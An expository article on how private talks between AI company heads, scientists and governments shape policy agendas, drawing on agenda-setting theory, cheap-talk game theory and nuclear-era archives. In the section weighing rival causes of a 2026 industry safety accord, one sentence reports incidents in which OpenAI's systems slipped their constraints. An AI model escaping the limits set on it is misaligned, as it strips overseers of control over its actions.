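# Technology leaders' private dialogues with governments on AI risk and their effect on policy agendas

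## Private channels between technology leaders and governments, and how their influence can be shown

A private channel is any closed exchange about policy between a government and people outside it. Company heads, scientists and former officials use such channels to discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) with governments, such as its use for hacking or making biological weapons, or developers losing control of their own systems. On 24 September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, at a state dinner in Washington, and they discussed AI regulation. Five days later President Donald Trump announced an accord in which six AI companies promised safety checks and outside audits. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a conversation at that dinner.

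The order of events does not show whether the conversation produced the accord. Politicians and company heads meet often, many of their talks presumably have no effect on policy, and governments make AI policy for several reasons. Distinguishing cause from coincidence requires more than one kind of evidence, and closed meetings leave little evidence.

### Kinds of channel

Channels differ in who convenes them, who attends, and what is shared outside the meetings. The convener is the person or body that calls the dialogue, picks its members and usually pays for it.

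In direct meetings, executives meet ministers, their staff or heads of government. The government usually convenes these meetings, the guest list is short, and the participants decide whether to disclose anything beyond the fact that they met. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI example, the working lunch at the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, to which France invited the heads of several AI companies.

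Companies can also convene or fund expert groups to advise on policy or set standards. The members of these industry-convened expert groups are mostly company staff and specialists whom the companies choose. The groups release finished documents, but not the drafts or disagreements behind them. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is the best-known such group for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

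Public authorities pick the members of a government advisory body and give some seats to industry. The membership list and final advice are normally public, even when the deliberations are not. The AI for Good Global Commission is an international version, with heads of state and AI executives among its roughly 44 members. It also shows that the categories overlap, since Tanner and colleagues list the head of the software company Salesforce as one of the three people who launched it, alongside the president of Rwanda and the head of the UN's telecommunications agency.

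Diplomats sort talks between rival countries into tracks. Track one talks are official talks between governments, and track two talks are unofficial ones between private citizens of different countries, often former officials and experts. In track 1.5 talks, serving officials join the non-officials but take part in a personal capacity. Think tanks and universities often run the unofficial talks, according to KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, as in the AI dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing. Many closed policy discussions follow the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs*, a brief from a think tank on AI policy, warns that participants could spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems or reveal how far their own country has got.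 It recommends safer subjects, such as lessons from regulation and ways of testing models.

### Why governments use them

R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, says in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is a private-sector invention, made with a lot of help from academia, and that no state has a monopoly on it. Companies therefore hold the models and employ most of the people who know what they can do. Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* (2025) adds that governments' own technical expertise has eroded for decades, so officials have fewer colleagues to ask.

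Officials also lack the time to sit through hundred-hour dialogues or write fifty-page studies of every question, Edelman says, so they rely on outsiders to explore directions for them. Because the talks are deniable, a government can pick up an idea from them or walk away. Sarah Beran, formerly the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council, told the KPBS story's reporter how this worked after direct talks between the American and Chinese militaries broke off in 2022. Her side floated ideas in track two meetings about the level and topics of renewed talks, then took the results into formal channels to negotiate.

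These channels are hard to check for the same reasons they are useful. An official who depends on a company for knowledge of its models has few ways to test what the company tells him, a problem economists have modelled formally. A conversation that both governments can disown will leave few written records.

### Agenda setting

Agenda setting means deciding which problems and options a government considers, as distinct from choosing among them. Maricopa's *Agendas and Agenda Setting* quotes the political scientist John Kingdon, who defined an agenda as the list of subjects or problems that officials are paying attention to. Officials can attend to only a few, and Kingdon's theory explains which ones get their attention.

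*From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes three streams that run through a political system more or less independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something the government ought to address. In the policy stream, analysts and experts develop proposals. The politics stream consists of elections, shifts in public mood and pressure from interest groups. A subject reaches the agenda when the streams meet in a brief "policy window". A crisis can open one, and so can a policy entrepreneur, someone who works across the streams and seizes the chance to promote an idea.

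A private talk can affect each stream differently. A scientist who persuades a minister that a model could help someone build a pathogen has changed the minister's list of problems, even if the scientist has no remedy in mind. A company that hands over a draft testing scheme has supplied a proposal. An executive who gets competitors to sign the same text has made the politics easier. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2026) argue in *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* that the largest technology companies now play all these roles. Signé, summarising their argument, notes that such companies can also promote one problem at the expense of another, for example the regulation of generative AI over the ethics of AI.

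Getting a subject onto the agenda does not by itself produce a policy. Signé reports a revision of Kingdon's theory by Øvald, who holds that a policy window produces a commitment to act, and that other people then bargain over its content. Technology leaders might therefore use a private channel to persuade a government that a risk is serious, yet have no influence on the remedy. They might also fail to stop a government from acting, then supply most of the policy's text.

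Keeping a subject off the agenda is also a form of influence. Political scientists call power at this early stage the second face of power, and it is easy to overlook. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, imagines a researcher who sees hardly any lobbying as a European directive passes and concludes that interest groups were ineffective, when they had already shaped the proposal before the European Commission approved it. Johannesson and Qvist, whose work Signé also reviews, describe how policy entrepreneurs control who takes part, steer attention away from contested points, and advance a plan in small steps so that decision-makers commit before they see all of it. A convener can do much of this by choosing whom to invite.

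### Four tests of influence

Dür treats influence as a causal relation between what an actor wants and what happens, and reviews the methods researchers use to detect it. Four tests drawn from those methods suit private channels: timing, text, testimony and rival explanations.

The timing test is whether policy changed after the contact. The September accord passes, since *Trump and China's Xi discuss AI, trade and Iran war* (Shivaram, 2026) puts the state dinner five days before it. In a study that Dür discusses, Maria Green Cowles argued that the European Round Table of Industrialists, a club of company heads, helped to bring about the Single European Act of the 1980s. The group's activity coincided with the relaunch of European integration. That timing alone would have been weak evidence, but she also showed that the group's members had access to the decision-makers and that its ideas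 appeared in the decisions.

It also misses officials who give way before anyone has spoken to them. Dür's example is European farm policy, where the Commission is likely to anticipate how the farm lobbies will react to any reform. If nobody recorded a private meeting, the researcher has no date to start from and may mistake the missing evidence for a lack of influence.

For the text test, a researcher compares what a group asked for with what the government issued, and looks for matching words or numbers. Schneider and Baltz, in work that Dür describes, turned this into a measure. They took the distance between a group's ideal outcome and a ministry's opening position, and subtracted the distance between that ideal and the final position:

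influence = |ideal − opening| − |ideal − final|

*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a memo by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a draft order gave the US government up to 90 days of early access to new models, some industry officials wanted 14, and the signed order allowed 30. The gap between the order and those officials' preference therefore shrank by 60 days: |14 − 90| − |14 − 30| = 76 − 16 = 60. The result would be the same if government officials had shortened the period for their own reasons.

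Comparing texts can detect influence even when all the lobbying was secret. But a stated demand may be a bargaining position, and closeness to the outcome is a poor guide to who influenced it. Dür cites a study of the 1992 climate convention that scored each party by how close the outcome was to its wishes. The United States scored much lower than the European Union or Japan, which Dür suspects is because the method penalises actors with extreme positions, however much they change the outcome. In September 2026, a group of advocacy organisations asked Trump, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), to publish the government's framework for reviewing frontier models. Outsiders cannot use this method while such a framework is confidential, because they have no policy text to compare.

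Testimony from participants is strongest when both sides give the same account, because each side has reasons to distort it. Lobbyists may exaggerate their influence to impress the members who pay them, or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. Officials like to say that they decided for themselves. Dür found that business lobbyists and campaign groups each complained that the other had the real power over European trade policy. Gold's account of the dinner rests on one unnamed source. Beran's account of the military talks is stronger because she was the official who used the channel, although she was about to become president of an organisation that runs track two dialogues.

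Even a candid private document can mislead. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to try to abolish the new federal railway commission, because it would eventually adopt the railways' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railways controlled their regulator. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that it shows only what one observer with a stake in the outcome expected to happen.

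The policy might have come anyway, and the September accord has several other possible causes. The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate* (2026) describes voter pressure on lawmakers and a run of incidents since July in which OpenAI's systems had slipped their constraints. *White House to convene Trump, Johnson and AI leaders Tuesday on safety* (2026) reports another dinner, a private one between Trump and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, two days before the accord. Kwak (2016), a law professor who believes that industries sway their regulators through social ties, concedes in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* that regulatory decisions always have more causes than are needed to produce them.

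Nobody can rule out every rival explanation, and researchers will only check those they think of. More than one explanation may also be true. For example, a string of accidents may prompt a government to act by opening a policy window, while a private conversation may supply the proposal it adopts.

A worse problem, which affects all four tests, is that people hear about the channels that worked. Participants have good reason to recount a meeting that led to a treaty but little reason to recount those that led to nothing, and if the talks were confidential, nobody else can report the failures. A collection of such stories will make private channels look more effective than they are. Dür notes a similar bias in academic case studies, which favour conflicts that drew public attention. He contrasts them with an American project that chose 98 issues by asking randomly selected lobbyists what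 they had last worked on. The project found that business was only slightly more successful than other groups.

Researchers can also miss influence, since no database records a proposal that a company quietly talked a minister out of. Dür expects that reconstructing a decision step by step will understate influence, because some steps will be missing, and that comparing demands with outcomes will overstate it. A finding supported by both methods deserves more trust than one supported by only one of them.

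### Regulatory capture and conflict of interest

Influence is not always harmful. A company that warns a minister of a real danger may influence policy for the better. Harmful influence is called regulatory capture, which means steering regulation away from the public interest and towards that of the regulated industry. Carpenter and Moss's fuller definition, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, adds that this must happen "consistently or repeatedly" and through the industry's own intent and action. Under this definition, a single favourable rule is not enough to show capture, and neither is a rule that happens to suit an industry that did nothing to bring it about.

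The public interest is the awkward part of the definition. In ProMarket, an online magazine on competition and regulation, Carpenter suggests looking for it in the statutes a legislature has passed and asking whether policy has departed from them. This helps less with AI, where much of the policy consists of voluntary commitments, which are public promises that companies make and no law enforces.

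A conflict of interest is a private stake that could bias an adviser's judgement, whether or not it does. It can exist without capture, which concerns what happens to regulation, and capture can occur without it. Carpenter and Moss mention an American telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in a series of industry-friendly decisions and, just over a year later, became a vice-president of a regulated company. If the commissioner already had such a job in view when voting, that was a conflict of interest, but it would not show that the decisions went against the public interest. Carpenter and Moss find capture plausible in this case but insist that it is far from proven.

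Kwak uses "cultural capture" to describe how regulators can adopt an industry's way of thinking because they know its people socially and respect their standing, without a conflict of interest such as a bribe or job offer. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) begins with Barbara Smiley, a Californian who sued Citibank in 1992 over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the main federal regulator of national banks proposed a rule that supported the bank's position. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, admits that cultural capture is hard to distinguish from ideology. An official who had always believed that banks need uniform national rules would have made the same proposal without ever meeting a banker.

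## What theory predicts about advice from interested experts

An official who cannot check a company's account of its own models can still learn from it, provided the company's interests are close enough to the government's. Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk, meaning claims that require no sacrifice from the speaker, bind nobody and cannot be verified by the listener. The standard model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), shows how much an adviser with a known stake can credibly say.

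### The cheap-talk model

Suppose the adviser is an AI company and the listener is a government. The company knows the true level of risk, t, which lies between 0 and 1. The government knows only that every level is equally likely. The company sends a message, and the government then chooses how strict its rules will be, a, on the same scale. The government wants strictness to match the risk. The company wants it higher by a fixed amount b, the bias, and both sides know b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance from its own ideal:

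government's loss = (a − t)²

company's loss = (a − t − b)²

Fully honest reporting is unstable. If the government believed every figure, a company with a bias of 0.05 that knew the risk was 0.40 would report 0.45 and get exactly the rules it wanted. If the government foresaw this and subtracted 0.05, the company would add 0.10 instead, and so on without end.

Vaguer messages can survive. Suppose the company may say only "low", "medium" or "high", and the government answers each with the midpoint of the range it covers. To exaggerate, the company must now jump a whole category, which may bring stricter rules than even it wants. The categories hold if a company exactly on a boundary is indifferent between the two messages, which happens when its ideal, t + b, lies halfway between the government's two responses. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of an MIT course on game theory, derives the boundaries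 from that condition:

next boundary = 2 × this boundary − previous boundary + 4b

Each category is therefore wider than the one below it by 4b. With a bias of 0.05, the difference is 0.2, so three categories have widths of 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, with cuts at 0.133 and 0.467. The government responds with 0.067, 0.3 or 0.733. At the first cut, the company wants 0.183, which is halfway between 0.067 and 0.3. A fourth category is impossible because the lowest would have a width of −0.05.

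In general, j messages are possible only if b is below 1/(2j(j − 1)), as *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) sets out. The limits are 1/4 for two messages, 1/12 for three and 1/24 for four. The last column of the table gives the average squared gap between rules and risk, as a share of its value when the government has no advice.

| Bias | Most messages possible | Cuts | Error that remains |
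|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133 and 0.467 | 19% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.3 | 37% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.1 | 73% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) | none | 100% |

Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, found mistakes in the original proof that such categories exist and corrected them, so the theorem still holds.

The government allows for the company's bias, so the company does not get stricter rules on average. But the bias makes the company's advice less precise, which leaves both sides worse off. If AI rules consistently lean towards what the companies want, then either officials misjudged the companies' stake or something other than information influenced them.

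Warnings lose the most precision at the top of the scale. A company biased towards alarm would like to report "high" risk in nearly every case. That report stays credible only if the government responds moderately, so the category has to include many moderate risks. With a bias of 0.05, the company gives the same warning for risks of 0.47 and 0.99. "Low" is more precise because a company that wants strict rules has little reason to understate the danger.

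For a company biased towards reassurance, the scale reverses and the cutoffs move to 0.533 and 0.867. "Low" then covers more than half of all cases, while the gravest warning covers a narrow range and is believable. A minister should therefore learn more from an alarm raised by a company that wants to avoid regulation than from the same alarm raised by one that would profit from it.

This pattern depends on the adviser already knowing the risk. In *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, Pei (2015) showed that it can reverse when the adviser must spend resources to learn the risk, so that an adviser with an upward bias is more precise about high values than about low ones. This matters for AI companies because they choose which dangers to spend money testing for.

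### How a government can learn more

Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, modeled a decision maker who consults two fully informed experts in turn. Consulting the second expert never helped when both were biased in the same direction, but always helped when their biases were opposed. If experts with opposed biases could also rebut each other, the decision maker could learn the whole truth. By this reasoning, an expert group filled by companies with the same stake is no more useful to a government than one of its members.

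AI companies do not all have the same stake in regulation. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers who let anyone download their models often cannot monitor how people use them. A rule requiring monitoring would hurt those developers more than it would hurt rivals who keep their models on their own servers, so a minister could learn something from hearing both.

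An adviser who cannot credibly state the size of two risks may still be able to say credibly which is larger, according to *Signaling Games* (2007), a survey of this branch of economics. A company that wants strict rules on everything has no particular reason to rank hacking above biological weapons unless it believes hacking is the greater risk. This argument fails if the company sells defenses against hackers, because it then has a commercial reason to rank hacking first.

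The problem changes when the government can check a company's evidence. *Signaling Games* gives the example of a pianist, who can prove that she plays at least as well as she just did but not that she plays no better, since she might have held back. Similarly, an AI company can show officials that a model finds software flaws, but a failed demonstration does not establish that the model is harmless. A company can therefore often back a warning with proof, and officials can treat missing proof as some evidence against the warning, but they have to take reassurance more on trust.

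Long conversations help less than one might expect. Wolitzky describes a scheme by Krishna and Morgan for an adviser with a bias of 0.10, who first reports whether the risk is above 0.2. The conversation then continues with probability 5/9. If it does, an adviser who reported a risk above 0.2 also says whether it is above 0.4. The possibility of being cut off makes the adviser more candid at the start, but the remaining error works out to 36%, down only from 37%.

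Delegation works far better than advice alone. In the same lecture, Wolitzky shows that a government whose adviser is biased towards strictness should let the adviser choose any policy up to a ceiling of 1 − b, where b is the size of the bias. With a bias of 0.05, this leaves about 3% of the error, compared with 19% under advice alone. If the adviser is biased towards laxity, the government should set a floor instead. Letting an industry write its own rules above a legal minimum can therefore be a sensible response to officials' lack of knowledge, and is not in itself evidence of capture. But the government must be able to enforce the minimum and keep its promise not to interfere above it.

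Governments can also build their own expertise, but Moreno de Barreda found in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (2010) that this can make an adviser's messages less informative. The government's own knowledge then has to make up for the information it loses from the adviser.

### When secrecy makes advice more truthful

A company that speaks in public addresses investors, customers and rivals as well as ministers. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, modelled a speaker who knows which of two states of the world is true and faces two listeners, each choosing between two actions. In private, the speaker is credible only if, in each state, the speaker gains more by telling that listener the truth than by lying. In public, both listeners hear the same message, so the speaker is credible only if, in each state, the gains and losses from telling them both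 the truth rather than lying add up to a net gain.

The table applies their conditions to a company that knows whether its new model is dangerous or safe. The numbers are invented. Each pair lists the gain from honesty if the model is dangerous, then the gain if it is safe.

| Situation | Minister | Other audience | Total in public | Where the minister can believe the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
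| The company wants the minister's help with a real danger, but investors would flee | +2, +2 | −5, +1 | −3, +3 | In private only |
| The company would hide a danger from the minister, but its customers need to know | −1, +2 | +3, +1 | +2, +3 | In public only |
| The company wants the minister always alarmed and investors always calm | +3, −1 | −1, +3 | +2, +2 | In public only |

Farrell and Gibbons call the first situation subversion, because the second audience ruins an honest relationship with the first. Their example is a summit between heads of state, where negotiating in public might produce only posturing. They call the second situation one-sided discipline and the third mutual discipline. In mutual discipline, neither audience would believe the company if it spoke to that audience alone, but its temptations to lie to each pull in opposite directions and can cancel out when it speaks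 to both together.

Secrecy makes advice more truthful when the adviser and the government want the same thing and outsiders would punish a true answer. If the adviser would like to mislead the government and outsiders give it a reason not to, secrecy makes the advice less truthful. A closed meeting about a flaw in a company's security is probably the first case, while one about which companies a licensing rule should cover looks more like the second.

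In Farrell and Gibbons's model, a speaker who would be honest with each listener in private will also be honest in public. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, added a third possible state and found cases where only private talk works. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) finds that witnesses to a conversation can raise the speaker's effective bias. In one of its examples, a bias of δ becomes δ + δ². A bias of 0.08 would then rise to 0.086, just past the limit of 1/12 for three credible messages, and only two would remain. Battaglini and Makarov's laboratory study, *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, found clear evidence that adding a second audience changes how the speaker communicates with the first.

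A speaker may also prefer to keep every audience uninformed. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss with two candidates for one promotion. Each will stay as long as she thinks she has a fair chance, so the boss keeps both by revealing nothing. A company has a similar reason to avoid public questioning if its vague statements keep ministers worried and investors hopeful, and it might go on making empty statements in private. Farrell and Gibbons leave open what a listener should infer when someone chooses to say privately what they could have said in public.

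### Experts, allies and captured regulators

In the cheap-talk model, an adviser influences officials by giving them information, and the officials know what stake the adviser has in their decision. The model predicts that they will discount the advice according to that stake, so the same warning will move them more when it runs against the adviser's interest. Three other accounts of expert influence predict something different.

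In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas described an epistemic community as a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about what causes a problem, how to test claims about it and what values policy should serve. Officials turn to such a network when they face a technical question they do not understand. If AI scientists influence governments this way, their advice should depend on the evidence, not on their employer. They should keep the same view when they move from a company to a university, and colleagues in rival countries should share it. Haas also expected members to withdraw from the debate if new findings undermined their causal beliefs, which an interest group would have no reason to do.

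*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) models lobbying as a grant of information, political intelligence and labour to legislators who already agree with the lobbyist but lack the time to act. Hall and Deardorff doubt that lobbyists usually change anyone's mind. Their model would explain why lobbyists spend so much effort on allies, who don't need persuading. It also fits Edelman's remark that officials cannot write a fifty-page study of every question. Under this theory, a company should mostly contact sympathetic officials, and its help should increase their output without changing their opinions. If the help stopped, they would produce fewer bills but keep their views.

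Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies the theory of regulatory capture to AI, quoting the economist George Stigler's 1971 conclusion that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Following Mancur Olson, Dickinson reasons that a few companies with a great deal at stake will organise, while millions of citizens with a little at stake each will not. Dickinson therefore argues against most new laws aimed at AI, since the largest technology firms would shape them. Stigler's theory implies that rules will favour established companies at the public's expense even when officials understand the technology perfectly well, so better information would not solve the problem.

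In Kwak's theory of cultural capture, officials absorb the views of people they know and respect, without any bargain. The theory predicts that two officials who start with the same beliefs and have the same career prospects will come to hold different views if only one of them mixes with people in the industry, and that officials will find an argument more convincing from an admired company than from an obscure one. Neither Haas nor Stigler would expect prestige to matter apart from expertise or money.

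Carpenter and Moss require more proof of capture than most people who allege it provide. A researcher must show that the case meets their definition and also state, in a way that others could dispute, what the public interest required. A company's private meeting with a minister is mainly evidence about the industry's intent and action. People publicly disagree about whether AI companies have captured policy in this sense.

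### Which way an AI company leans

An AI company could gain by overstating risk. Ball objects to rules triggered by a model's characteristics because, as the frontier moves, they will eventually apply to smaller firms that may be unable to comply. An established company might welcome that effect. A company might also ask for regulation to gain legal protection, since Ball's own proposal would give developers who accept private oversight some protection from lawsuits over misuse by their customers. Warnings of immense danger also imply that a company's technology is very powerful, which may impress investors and recruits.

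The same company could gain by understating risk, since rules cost money and delay products. It might even exaggerate what future systems could do while playing down faults in the one it sells today, in which case no single value of b would describe its bias.

Several kinds of evidence would help show whether concern about risk or commercial interest drives a company's advice. One is how the company responds to a remedy that addresses the danger but gives it no commercial advantage, such as compulsory testing that the state pays for at small firms. A company that wanted a barrier against rivals should lose interest. Another is whether the company describes the risk to ministers and investors in the same way. A third is whether its assessment changes with new test results or with its position in the market. Actions that cost the company money, such as delaying a profitable release, are better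 evidence than statements, although a delay can also have commercial causes. Much of this evidence is hidden when the dialogue is private, because outsiders see neither the warning nor the request that came with it.

Theory does not establish whether a company's bias is 0.05, which would make its advice useful, or 0.25, which would make it worthless. The model also assumes that the adviser knows the true risk, but Ball points out that researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work. A sincere but mistaken executive may give the same warning as a calculating one. Even in the model, officials may ignore everything a company says. The company then has no reason to choose its words carefully, which justifies their distrust. Repeated meetings might lead an adviser to protect a reputation for honesty, but according to *Signaling Games*, concern for reputation can make messages more or less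 informative, depending on the case.

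## What archives show about private channels in nuclear policy

Nuclear policy is a good test of these theories because governments have opened many of their secret files from the 1940s to the 1970s, so historians can compare what outsiders told leaders in private with what the leaders did next. The American files are much fuller than the Soviet ones, which weakens the evidence in the most famous cases.

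### Einstein's letter, 1939

In the summer of 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard wanted to warn President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. He drafted a letter for Albert Einstein to sign and gave it to Alexander Sachs, a financier who could get an appointment at the White House. The letter is dated 2 August, but Sachs did not deliver it until 11 October. The Library of Congress (2020) says Sachs waited for a meeting because he feared the letter might go unnoticed. OSTI's *Einstein Letter*, a history from the US Energy Department, attributes the delay to Roosevelt's preoccupation with events in Europe.

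Sachs read the letter aloud and added his own remarks about what the research could mean in German hands. According to The Spokesman-Review, he also brought his own 800-word summary, so the physicists' warning reached Roosevelt partly in a financier's words. Eight days later, in *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein*, Roosevelt (1939) wrote that the material had led him to convene a board of the head of the Bureau of Standards and representatives of the Army and Navy, and that Sachs would work with it.

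This is unusually good evidence of agenda setting. The contact came first, the board took up the subject of the letter, and the President gave the letter as his reason. The policy that followed was tiny, however. The new committee recommended buying uranium oxide and funding more experiments, but *Einstein to Roosevelt, August 2, 1939* (2015), an account reposted on a blog, puts the first grant at only $6,000, for graphite. Sachs wrote to Roosevelt again in March 1940, enclosing new information from Einstein, and a copy of the President's reply in Szilard's papers shows him arranging another meeting.

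British findings strengthened the case later that year, and the full bomb project began only in 1942. Einstein's letter is therefore a much better explanation for the committee than for the bomb. Retellings have also added to the story. In The Spokesman-Review's account, Roosevelt promised Einstein a committee that included Szilard and two other physicists, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, but Roosevelt's letter mentions none of them.

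### The Acheson-Lilienthal board, 1946

In January 1946 the State Department asked five consultants to work out how the world might control atomic energy. *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Lilienthal, Barnard and colleagues, 1946) lists the members. David Lilienthal ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, and J. Robert Oppenheimer had directed the Los Alamos laboratory. The other three were company executives: Chester Barnard, president of New Jersey Bell Telephone; Charles Thomas, a vice-president of the chemical company Monsanto; and Harry Winne, a vice-president of General Electric. Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, chaired the official committee above them.

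The consultants worked on the problem almost full time for more than seven weeks and visited the plants at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, as they recount in the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. They doubted that inspectors could police dangerous plants that nations ran themselves, so they proposed an international authority to own the uranium mines and operate those plants.

The board easily passes the text test. In a foreword to the report by Barnard and colleagues, the Secretary of State called the report mainly the consultants' own work. The consultants contributed the proposal for international control, but they did not put the issue on the agenda. They told the State Department that they had started from a political commitment the United States had already made.

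The executives had a conflict of interest, because their employers had a stake in how governments organised the atomic industry. Time later reported that General Electric and one other company held almost half, by value, of the US Atomic Energy Commission's contracts with major companies, and that Monsanto had a share of the rest. General Electric ran the commission's plant at Hanford. The case for capture is weaker, because the plan would have handed the most dangerous part of the industry to an international body. That body might have hired the same contractors, but a company that only wanted contracts could have asked for something simpler.

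The consultants soon lost control of the text. President Harry Truman chose another financier, Bernard Baruch, to present the plan at the United Nations. Baruch added penalties for violators that no country could veto in the Security Council, a change that neither Acheson nor Lilienthal accepted. The United States also insisted on keeping its bombs until it was satisfied that the controls worked. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan. It might well have rejected the original version too, since it was already working on its own bomb.

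### Pugwash and the 1963 test ban

In 1955 Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell issued a manifesto calling for an end to the arms race. Two years later the industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. This was the first of the Pugwash Conferences. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, Rani tests the claims of their influence one by one, and notes that Soviet and American scientists had had almost no other opportunity to discuss nuclear policy. The Soviet government hoped to use the conferences for propaganda. It controlled which of its scientists could go and watched what they said.

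In its newsletter, Pugwash (1987) took pride in having contributed "in some degree" to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which ended Soviet and American tests in the atmosphere. It also took credit for helping with most of the other major arms agreements up to 1979. Pugwash depends on donors, which gives it good reason to make such claims. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista makes a more detailed case in *Unarmed Forces* (1999). According to Physics Today's review of the book, he traces how Nikita Khrushchev's approach to a test ban changed up to the signing of the treaty.

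The timing test provides little evidence of Pugwash's influence here, because the two governments were already acting in public. Khrushchev stopped Soviet tests in 1958, and President Dwight Eisenhower joined him five months later. Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* credits that moratorium with helping to bring about the treaty. Scientists may have influenced both leaders, but the sequence of events would look much the same if they had not.

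Informal talks may even have done some damage. In the winter of 1962–63, conversations outside the formal negotiations led Soviet leaders to believe that Washington would accept fewer inspections on Soviet territory than it actually would. Khrushchev felt misled when the Americans asked for more. The treaty did not cover underground tests, the kind for which the Americans wanted inspectors. The timing is consistent with the misunderstanding having contributed to that outcome, but the two sides had been arguing about inspections for years, so its main effect may have been lost goodwill rather than a narrower treaty. Deniable talks are prone to such misunderstandings because nobody keeps an agreed record.

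### Missile defence, 1964–1967

The best case for Pugwash's influence concerns anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming missiles. In the early 1960s both superpowers were developing ABMs, and some American scientists came to think the weapons would make both countries less safe. The cheapest way to counter a defence is to build enough warheads to overwhelm it, so ABMs would speed up the arms race.

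Missile defences would also make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 warheads and a defence that can stop 200 (the numbers are invented). Neither defence would be much use against a full attack. But if one country struck first and destroyed 800 of the other's warheads, its own defence could stop the remaining 200. Each country would have a reason to fire first, and to fear that the other would.

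Rani finds no evidence that Pugwash generated this idea, which American scientists had worked out at home, but the meetings did spread it. The head of the Soviet delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical in January 1964. He was more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings, and two American scientists who saw him before and after thought the meetings had changed his mind. By then the Americans were proposing a treaty to limit ABMs, according to Von Hippel (1989) in *Arms Control Physics*.

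American officials were proposing the same thing. On 16 January 1964, William Foster, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had lunch with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Foster suggested that both countries could do without a major ABM system, which he expected to cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion. *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (Nazarkin, 2021) takes this account from Dobrynin's memoirs. Soviet leaders could therefore have first heard the proposal from their own ambassador.

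The scientists did much of their persuading in the Soviet-American Disarmament Study group, a smaller forum that grew out of Pugwash. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *RG XXI-B* describes the group's American half as an academy committee that the Ford Foundation began to fund in 1963. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, chaired the committee from that year until the project ended in 1975.

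Papers from late 1967 show how the group dealt with both governments. In October, Doty (1967) wrote to Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, that Soviet scientists had invited the group to Moscow, apparently with the approval of the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. Doty had heard that official talks probably could not start before the 1968 American election, but that scientists could start right away. He asked how to avoid doing anything "contrary to US interests", and admitted that he could not be sure how the channel connected with decision-makers in Moscow.

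The covering note in the National Security Council's *Soviets Invite US Scientists to Arms Control Meeting* (1967) calls the invitation a sign of interest but possibly "a fishing expedition" ahead of official talks. According to the attached intelligence report, Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had been trying to arrange such a meeting since late 1966. He wanted no publicity, in case China used the meeting for propaganda. In a preliminary comment, the CIA said that Soviet scientists had favoured talks all year and had named the Soviet military as their biggest obstacle.

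On 5 December American officials briefed the scientists who were about to travel. *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967), published by the National Security Archive, records that nearly all the Soviet specialists thought the most useful result would be a Soviet agreement to official talks. If anyone raised America's new multiple-warhead missiles, the scientists were to say that the missiles were a response to uncertainty about Soviet defences. Foy Kohler, a senior State Department official, advised the group to stop saying "freeze" because the word had acquired bad connotations.

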